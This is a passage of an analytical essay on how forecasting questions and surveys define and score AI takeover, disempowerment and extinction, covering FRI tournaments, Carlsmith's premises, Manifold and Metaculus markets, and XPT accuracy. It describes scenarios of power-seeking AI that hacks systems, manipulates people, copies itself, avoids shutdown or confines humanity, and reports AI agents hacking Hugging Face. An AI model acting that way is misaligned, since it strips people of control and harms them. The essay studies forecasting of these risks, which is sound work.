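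They then discussed how to word a question about takeover, and Rosenberg said FRI hoped to use such details in future questions. Greenblatt thought AI control should count as takeover only if humanity didn't intend the AIs to be its successors, or if it did but they are "importantly misaligned". One test of misalignment is whether the group that appointed them would think, looking back, that keeping control or having better-aligned AIs would have been much better.

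This condition addresses a false positive that concerns people who would welcome AI successors. If a future government hands power to AI systems and its citizens are glad of it a century later, the handover isn't a catastrophe under Greenblatt's wording. But the condition makes the answer depend on what the appointing group would think. By then its members might be dead, or the AIs might have persuaded them that all is well. The clairvoyant would have to decide whether a manipulated opinion counts. Greenblatt called it unfortunate that the wording "has to be so complex".

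The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad, and lists this as something for later projects to improve.

Asking about value directly, without criteria, is no easier. One survey of people interested in AI risk asked how likely it is that the overall value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". In the discussion under *How likely do you think it is that the overall value*, one reader could imagine some people regarding 90% of the possible value as essentially a win, while another thought losing 10% would be an existential catastrophe. Two respondents who expect the same future could therefore give opposite answers.

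### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

One participant in FRI's project suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues included three forms of extinction (caused by people using AI, by AI intentionally, or by AI accidentally), a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in average well-being, based on people's ratings of their own lives, to below 4 out of 10. They made the outcomes mutually exclusive and asked for the chance that any of them would happen in each of three periods.

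| Period | Worried group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its median for this wider set of outcomes by the same date was less than five times as high. Over the full thousand years, the two groups were close, at 40% and 30%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from adding less extreme outcomes, and the rest came from the longer horizon. The groups still disagree widely about timing, since the worried group expects nearly all of the danger this century and the sceptics expect most of it later.

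The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%. Each sceptic's own forecasts could still be consistent, because the median can come from a different person in each row.

Almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% probability before 2100 was for outcomes that leave people alive, so a question limited to extinction would have made them look almost unconcerned. Their medians for the three forms of extinction were 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Their median for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI was 4%, twice the worried group's 2%.

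A fall in well-being is the only one of these outcomes that doesn't require mass death. But well-being is measured by how people feel about their lives, and someone can be content without having any power. If AI systems confined humanity in comfort and the average person rated life at 7, none of the outcomes would have occurred. A long depression that AI caused by accident could meet the criterion even if people still governed themselves. The ratings would also be hard to trust if the AI systems in charge ran the surveys or could influence respondents.

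### Asking who is in charge

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The statement also required AI's power over people to be at least as great as the power people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the 11 sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

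The median worried participant expected AI to be in charge by 2045, which implies a chance of at least about 50%, but put the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 20%. Someone who held both views would give at least about a 30% chance to futures where AI runs the world and neither extinction nor collapse has happened by 2100. The question about extinction and collapse left those futures out. The forecasts don't show how many of them that person would consider good, and some participants said they didn't necessarily regard AI's displacement of humans as bad.

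The sceptics' median date is also surprising because they gave powerful AI a median 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and AI to gain physical skills much later than mental ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which Rosenberg and colleagues say doesn't fit their criteria cleanly.

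FRI's question about whether powerful AI exists resolves yes if more than 60% of a panel of prominent American economists, whom the Clark Center regularly polls, agree or strongly agree that AI has passed the 95% mark. The resolver has a clear procedure even though "cognitive performance" is vague. The question about who is in charge has no such panel. Its answer depends on when each forecaster would agree with the statement, so two forecasters who expect the same events could give different dates.

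A panel could in principle decide whether AI has taken over, but if hostile AIs had taken over, its members might no longer be free to say so.

### Breaking a takeover into premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of disempowerment from a chain of premises about the years up to 2070. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

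| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its situation, at an acceptable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
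| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 5.4%, and all six to about 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The most useful feature of the chain is that it separates the last two premises. The fifth, that AI permanently disempowers humanity, is a claim about what happens, while the sixth, that this is a catastrophe, depends partly on values. A forecaster who would welcome AI successors can agree with everyone else on the fifth premise and give the sixth a low probability. FRI's date question doesn't separate the two issues, since its forecasts include futures that forecasters would welcome.

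The fifth premise is still loosely worded. "Permanent" raises the same problem as a million-year collapse, and Carlsmith gave no number for how much control people must lose. When he surveyed the report's reviewers, he warned them that some of the claims were imprecise but asked for rough probabilities anyway, because he thought even these were better than words such as "plausible". A resolver can measure only the trillion-dollar figure in the fourth premise, and a very expensive accident could reach it without any loss of control.

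In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 directly, without working through the chain of steps. Its combined forecast was 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before AI of the kind Carlsmith describes. The later date and this assumption account for some of the difference from Carlsmith's 5%, but the forecasters also made their own judgements about how likely takeover is, so the two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

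Asked for his probability of doom in a podcast on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt replied that it would depend on how one operationalised doom, and he also started with the chance of misaligned AI takeover.

### Choosing between whole futures

Some questions cover the future as a whole, such as one on Metaculus about whether there will be "a positive transition" to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI. The community gave this a 65% chance when the question had 109 forecasts. The remaining 35% can't serve as a forecast of disempowerment, because a future that isn't "positive" could be a world with no people, a dictatorship, or a comfortable world that has wasted most of its potential.

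Another Metaculus question uses five scenarios that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described in 2023. In "AI-Fizzle", AI progress stalls. In "Futurama", most people benefit from AI, while in "AI-Dystopia", governments and companies use similar technology for surveillance and control. In the other two, AI far surpasses people and either creates a paradise ("Singularia") or wipes them out ("Paperclipalypse").

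This format requires forecasters to divide 100% among the scenarios, so raising the probability of one means lowering that of at least one other. It also separates dystopia from extinction. However, a world in which AI systems seize power and confine the survivors fits no scenario well, because people are still in charge in AI-Dystopia and nobody is left in Paperclipalypse. A resolver would have to choose the nearest match, and forecasters would have to guess which one.

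### Numeric triggers for disempowerment

In the Conditional Trees project, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question with no need for a judgement about who is in charge. The "administrative disempowerment warning shot" resolves to yes if, by 2030, AI systems in a single country do any of the following:

- freeze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
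- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or more
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or more
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year or more.

Governments, banks and courts keep records of most of these things. The criteria also describe a loss of power, so the question can resolve to yes even if nobody dies.

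The thresholds apply to each country separately, so they are easy to meet in a small one. In a country of 400,000 people, 1% is 4,000 account holders. A faulty anti-fraud system that froze their savings and took 13 months to fix might satisfy the question, though it would do little to bring about AI rule. A dictator who used AI to keep the opposition from voting might also satisfy it, even though a human would hold the power. None of the five triggers would apply if people grew rich while their votes and work stopped mattering.

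The question is only meant as a warning sign, and FRI judged it by how much its answer would change forecasts of extinction.

### The value of information

FRI's measure of this is the value of information. Write C for the warning event and U for the ultimate outcome, here AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*:

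D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The formula accounts for how much the event would change a forecaster's mind and how likely she thinks it is. A shocking event that she considers nearly impossible usually adds little.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and the warning event a 5% chance. She would raise her extinction forecast to 4.7% if the warning event happened and lower it to about 0.8% if it didn't. The warning event's VOI is about 0.0020, which is about 3.6% of the maximum, the roughly 0.056 she would get from an oracle who told her whether extinction will happen.

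This is close to what the administrative disempowerment question scored. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the percentages of eight superforecasters and compared their own questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms:

| Question | Deadline | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% |
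| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |
| Best of the popular platform questions | Varies | 0.28% |

The disempowerment question came second, with more than half the score of the deaths question and nearly 13 times that of the best popular question. The comparison with the deaths question is a little unfair, because the disempowerment question runs only until 2030 and the deaths question runs until 2050. An event is more likely to happen over a longer period, and a higher probability usually raises the score of an unlikely event.

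The scores measure only what forecasters would learn about the chance of the population falling below 5,000. If a superforecaster thought that AI systems excluding 5% of citizens from an election would make permanent AI rule much more likely but extinction no more likely, the question would score zero for her. The 3.55% may therefore understate how much forecasters would learn from the question about disempowerment. The average also comes from only eight forecasters, so one or two of them could have produced much of it. The experts in the project also found the question particularly informative, though McCaslin and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between such small groups.

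### Do the warning signs point in one direction?

The question about power-seeking AI shows how hard it can be to turn a warning sign into resolution criteria. It resolves to yes if an AI hacks systems, acquires significant resources, manipulates people or behaves in similar ways, and developers then have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a resolver would still have to decide whether stopping them amounted to disabling an AI and whether it cost more than $5 million.

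Forecasters may also disagree about what a warning sign means. In the project with the sceptics and the worried group, one of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". Some worried participants said a "yes" would make them *less* worried, because it would mean evaluators had found the danger in time. Others thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner.

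Learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between the two participants Rosenberg and colleagues used as typical from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would reassure the worried participant. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

Economic growth is an even less reliable sign. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants across both groups said they would raise their probability of existential catastrophe, eight would lower it, and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be evidence that dangerous AI was coming. If a question used growth as a proxy for losing control, about as many forecasters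 would read it one way as the other.

### Surveys that name disempowerment

The simplest method is to use the word "disempowerment" in the question. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. Across this question and two variants, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

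This wording covers takeovers with survivors, which FRI's definition mostly doesn't. But a 10% answer doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. One researcher might mean a 10% chance that everyone dies, while another might mean 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for disempowerment. The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to decide how much worse off people must be before losing power is as bad as extinction.

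In the same survey, researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions may explain part of it. If forecasts for two descriptions of full automation can differ by 56 years, small changes to the definition of "disempowerment" could plausibly move the 10% a good deal. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals from which it drew its invitation list.

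DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, covers a survey on a similar question, in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the US Defense Department. Unless it is defined further, "lose control" could mean anything from a single runaway program to permanent AI rule, and a defence official might reasonably think first of a weapon that stops responding to commands.

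The MIT AI Risk Initiative's expert panel made political damage one of several ways to reach its threshold, alongside deaths and financial losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes this damage as civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy. Panelists answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds.

The panel forecast 24 risks, including the concentration of power through AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports an 18% chance that it causes catastrophic harm by 2030, the third-highest of all the risks. A ruler or company can gain power without killing a million people, so the experts who gave high answers were probably thinking largely of political damage. According to IDM, concentration of power was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even after the experts allowed for cost-effective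 mitigations. The criterion doesn't require the damage to last, however, so a crisis that voters reversed in 2032 could count. It covers both people who use AI to gain power and AI systems that take it.

### How the methods compare

The table tests each method against the scenario in which AI takes control by force, kills few people and confines the rest for ever.

| Method | Example | Forecast | Would it count the scenario? | Main weakness |
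|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long duration | FRI's unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (worried) | No | Nobody can observe a million years |
| Well-being and population limits | FRI's survey of outcomes, before 2100 | 7.6% (sceptics), 35% (worried) | Only if people rate their lives below 4 | Misses people who are content but powerless |
| Forecaster's own judgement | Year in which AI is the main force | 2450 (sceptics), 2045 (worried) | Yes | Includes futures that many would welcome |
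| Chain of premises | Carlsmith, by 2070 | About 5% | Yes | No measure of "permanent disempowerment" |
| Numeric triggers | Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% of maximum value of information | Probably, if it happened by 2030 | A temporary or local failure can count |
| Survey wording | AI Impacts | 10% median | Yes | Can't be separated from extinction |

The methods that count disempowerment without deaths rely on somebody's judgement, except for numeric triggers, which also count much milder events. Carlsmith's chain of premises handles this trade-off best, because it confines the value judgement to one premise. A question writer could improve it by adding triggers like McCaslin and colleagues' to the fifth premise and applying them to most of the world for decades instead of to one country for months. For example, disempowerment might mean that AI systems no human can overrule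 have controlled most of the world's armed forces and energy supply for 30 years. This version would miss gradual losses of influence in which people keep the formal right to overrule AI but never use it. A resolver would also still have to decide whether anyone could in practice overrule the systems.

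## Can these questions ever be resolved and scored?

A forecasting question needs someone alive to resolve it and someone alive to receive the reward. A large enough catastrophe would leave neither, so these questions are least likely to be resolved and scored when the true answer is "yes".

### Who collects if the answer is yes?

Suppose a Manifold market puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100 at 10%. A "yes" share that would pay 100 mana then costs 10. A trader who believes the chance is 30% would normally want to buy, because she'd expect to get back three times what she paid. But the share pays only if AI kills everyone, including her. A "no" share costs 90 mana and pays 100 in every future where she is alive to spend it. If she cares only about mana, "no" is the better purchase even if she thinks extinction is likely.

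Few traders will bother to push the price down to zero, though. A profit of 10 mana on 90, paid in 2100, is a return of about 0.14% a year, and Scrooge McDuck points out that holders of "no" can earn more elsewhere. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov's list of such markets, concludes that many of them work as "mana-weighted polls". In early 2025, Manifold's prices for AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12% or 13%. Traders may have thought that AI would kill everyone by 2060 or not at all, or they may have largely ignored the later dates.

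The effect also depends on the threshold. Let *q* be the probability a trader gives the event, and *s* the chance that she'll be able to collect if it happens. Mana she keeps in her account is no use to her either if she dies, so the highest price worth paying for a "yes" share, as a fraction of its payout, is

*qs* / (1 − *q* + *qs*).

This is the probability of the event given that she survives to be paid. The table uses a *q* of 12%, the median forecast of the XPT's AI experts for the 10% criterion, and assumes that Manifold survives whenever the trader does.

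| What the trader expects if the event happens | Chance she can collect | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0% | 0% |
| One person in ten dies | 90% | 10.9% |
| A 25% chance that everyone dies, otherwise 30% of people do | 52.5% | 6.7% |
| A 95% chance that everyone dies, otherwise 30% of people do | 3.5% | 0.5% |

The first row is an extinction question, and the other three could all describe a question with the 10% criterion. That criterion nearly removes the problem for a trader who expects most people to survive, but barely reduces it for one who thinks an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would kill the rest. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, made the second point about the Manifold market on AI killing more than 5% of humans, which was trading at 5%. He thought AI would kill everyone in most such cases, and that traders were therefore pricing only the unlikely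 case where half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

Prices therefore understate the beliefs of the most worried traders by the largest factor. The distortion mostly disappears at the lowest threshold in Scrooge McDuck's series, because almost every trader would survive a disaster that killed 10,000 people. There is also an exception at the highest threshold. The creator of the Manifold market that counts only biological humans noted that winners could still collect if everyone uploaded their minds.

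### The joke about forecasting the minimum

Metaculus forecasters don't have to buy a position, so an honest answer costs them no money up front. But the scoring has the same problem, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters receive their scores whatever happens, and extinction would prevent that. One user joked that the best strategy on extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest probability allowed, since the forecaster gets the most points if humanity survives and nobody will be interested in the result if it doesn't.

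Under today's Baseline score, if humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would earn 84.8 points for entering 10% and 99.9 points for entering 0.1%, so lying would gain them about 15 points.

Other forecasters replied that hardly anyone will be there to receive those points. One put the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, that a given user is alive at 1%, and that a living user still cares at 15%. The product is about one in 11,000, which makes the expected gain from lying roughly a thousandth of a point. Another thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher, but even a tenfold increase would raise the gain to only about a hundredth of a point, which even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh.

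The defence is weaker for questions with closer deadlines. A forecaster on a question that ends in 2032 can expect to be alive, have an account, and care about her ranking when it ends. The people who rejected the joke conceded that it may have some merit for such questions, and one suggested treating forecasters who put points ahead of accuracy as breaking a shared norm.

### A market cancelled before its answer

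Yudkowsky tried to avoid the payoff problem with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market is due to resolve as "N/A" at the start of 2027, three years before the deadline, and Manifold will then return everyone's mana. Until then, gains and losses count towards each trader's current wealth. A trader who buys "yes" at 10% and sells at 15% has 50% more mana to bet elsewhere, whether or not AI ever wipes out humanity.

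The price then measures what traders expect other traders to pay over the following months. It is still connected to the risk of extinction, because some people bet what they believe, and evidence about AI changes their beliefs. If nobody bet this way, any price could persist, whether 5% or 25%, because a trader who expects everyone else to stay at that price has no reason to move it.

The early cancellation also leaves out part of the risk. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at 10%, including 2 percentage points before 2027. If she is alive at the end of 2026, she will put the remaining risk at 8.2% (0.08 / 0.98), and she should expect that price just before cancellation if the other traders agree with her.

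Yudkowsky's market stood at 21% on 27 September 2023 and at 13% in early 2025, when an ordinary Manifold market with the same deadline was at 5%. Part of the gap may come from the cancellation rule, which gives people a reason to buy "yes". Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views, and the two prices aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more.

The Manifold user Metastable created a side market on whether the main market's price in the third quarter of 2026 would be higher than the 21% of September 2023. In June 2026 its 21 traders gave that a 12% chance. Unlike the main market, the side market can pay traders who are right, but they are forecasting the main market's price, not the event itself. When Manifold cancels the main market, the cancellation won't show whether 21% or 13% was more accurate.

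Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, a market about what will have contributed to humanity's survival, resolves as "N/A" first and then resolves again in 2060. One commenter complained that this structure has no consequences for people with bad opinions. The commenter viewed an earlier market of Yudkowsky's more favorably, since it would never resolve but its price would keep moving, rewarding and punishing traders as events unfolded.

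### Who would count the dead?

An extinction question is easy to resolve as "no", because a living resolver is enough to show that humanity has survived. A "yes" under the 5,000 criterion would leave at most a few thousand people, who would have more urgent work than recording the result. The 10% criterion is the one somebody might plausibly have to apply after a disaster, and they would need population figures from before and after it.

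The population estimates from before and after a catastrophe would both be inexact. If the population really fell by 10% and the resolver's estimate of the survivors is 2% too high, the measured fall is 8.2%. If the estimate is 2% too low, the measured fall is 11.8%. Errors of that size seem likely after a catastrophe that has killed census workers, emptied cities and moved hundreds of millions of people across borders.

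Disruptions much smaller than a catastrophe already stop some questions from resolving. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve forecasting questions. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after strict checks for clarity and duplicates. A human expert resolved 100 of these by hand and judged that three had to be annulled, meaning that they had no valid answer. Two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figures, and in the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

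Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of questions on Metaculus, where people write and review them, are annulled. They add that professionally curated questions often end in disputes. The comparison favours their own system, but the Metaculus figure is a useful baseline. If each of the three links in the Ragnarök chain independently had an 8% chance of annulment, there would be a 22% chance that at least one was annulled. Those links also have to last until about 2100, whereas the system's questions ran for less than three months.

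Annulment biases forecasts in the same way as the payoff problem because a catastrophe makes it more likely. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and that half of all catastrophes would leave the question unresolved. Of the cases that do resolve, 5.3% resolve to "yes" (0.05 / 0.95), so she gets the best expected score by forecasting about half of what she believes. Some question writers deliberately allow for annulment after a catastrophe. In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason*, the market resolves as "N/A" if humanity is extinct. If civilisation has collapsed or data is lacking, it either resolves as "N/A" or Manifold's staff decide.

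The platform hosting a question also has to be running when the question resolves. A 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 implies about a 3.5% chance of it closing each year. Some people who created markets on Manifold have left instructions in case they die. The creator of *If humanity survives to 2100*, who plans to poll experts in that year, wants whoever is then in charge to repeat the poll as closely as possible. The creator of a market that Yudkowsky was meant to settle said it would resolve as "N/A" if Yudkowsky died, pass to the creator's next of kin if the creator died, and probably never resolve if everyone died. Kendiukhov's list includes a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

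A panel of judges can help when data are missing. One question in *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, is about how much less computing power AI systems will need to match the best April 2023 results on a set of tests. No agency publishes that number, so the question resolves to a "resolution council's best estimate". A council could estimate a death toll in the same way. It could also decide whether AI caused the deaths, which no statistical office would try to do.

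The council can still resolve a question when a source disappears or a clause turns out to be vague, but the answer then depends partly on the council's judgement, and forecasters may start to predict its decision instead of the event. Over 75 years, the council would also need rules for replacing its members. If its members were spread over several continents, it might still be able to meet after a regional war or a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, but it might not if a hostile AI controlled communications.

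### How much would a "no" teach anyone?

Suppose a resolver in 2100 correctly records that AI has not reduced humanity below 5,000. The XPT's median forecasts, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, imply probabilities of 99.62% and 97% for that "no". Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. On the 10% criterion, where the medians were 2.13% and 12%, a "no" would raise that confidence to 52.7%.

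Survival for a century would therefore be almost no help in choosing between forecasts that differ by a factor of eight. A "yes" resolution would favour the experts by eight to one, but few people would be alive to use that result. Forecasters need other evidence to decide whose judgement to trust.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, in which teams predict each other's median forecasts, is one way to score forecasts when the outcome is too far off to wait for. Karger and colleagues call it a "silver standard", compared with the gold standard of checking forecasts against events. They want every long-range question to be paired with a reciprocal one, so that each forecaster gives her own probability and also predicts the other team's. They report that, in the short run, people who do well on reciprocal scoring tend to do well when their forecasts are checked against events.

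The method can fail if forecasters find an easier way to match one another. If both teams agree to answer 5% to every question, everyone gets a perfect score without thinking about the questions. Karger and colleagues want rules that make honest effort the only equilibrium, the only situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing her answer alone. They randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and try to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

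Forecasters can coordinate without talking, though. Anyone who noticed that many estimates in the XPT's background materials were exactly 5% could guess that others would give forecasts near 5%.

Reciprocal scoring is also a poor test of a forecaster who is right when the others are wrong. If she gives extinction a 20% chance because of an argument that nobody else has understood, then to score well she should still predict a median of about 1% for the other team. A good score shows that she can predict other forecasters, which is evidence about extinction only if people who are good at that are also good at judging extinction risk. The XPT's best reciprocal forecasters gave AI extinction a lower chance than other superforecasters did, and this problem weakens the argument that the risk is therefore lower.

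In their 2025 paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views once embarrassing feedback is far enough away. But someone who believed, for good reasons, that AI would become dangerous only after 2040 would also make extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, although it is an error about people rather than AI.

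### What the XPT's first results showed

The other substitute is to check short-range questions from the same tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They include questions on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

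Forecasters underestimated AI progress badly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the results, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
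| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply each column, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them, so the true figure is much lower. Even so, four results within three years gave much stronger evidence about whose forecasts of AI progress were better than a century of survival would give about whose forecasts of extinction were better.

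By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

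Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would give a population collapse almost no chance, so it would look accurate every year until a collapse occurred.

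The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and every long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts were less wrong about AI progress and more worried about AI, but this comparison of individuals doesn't support the conclusion that their forecasts of catastrophe are better.

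Accuracy may still matter for judging long-run risk despite this result. A score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The score also combines questions about AI with ones about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI very well could still have an average score. A forecaster can also be right about how fast AI systems improve but wrong about whether they will harm anyone. For now, nobody can use the XPT's track record to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

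The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One depends solely on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. Others cover the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two. After that, the institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from those who don't.
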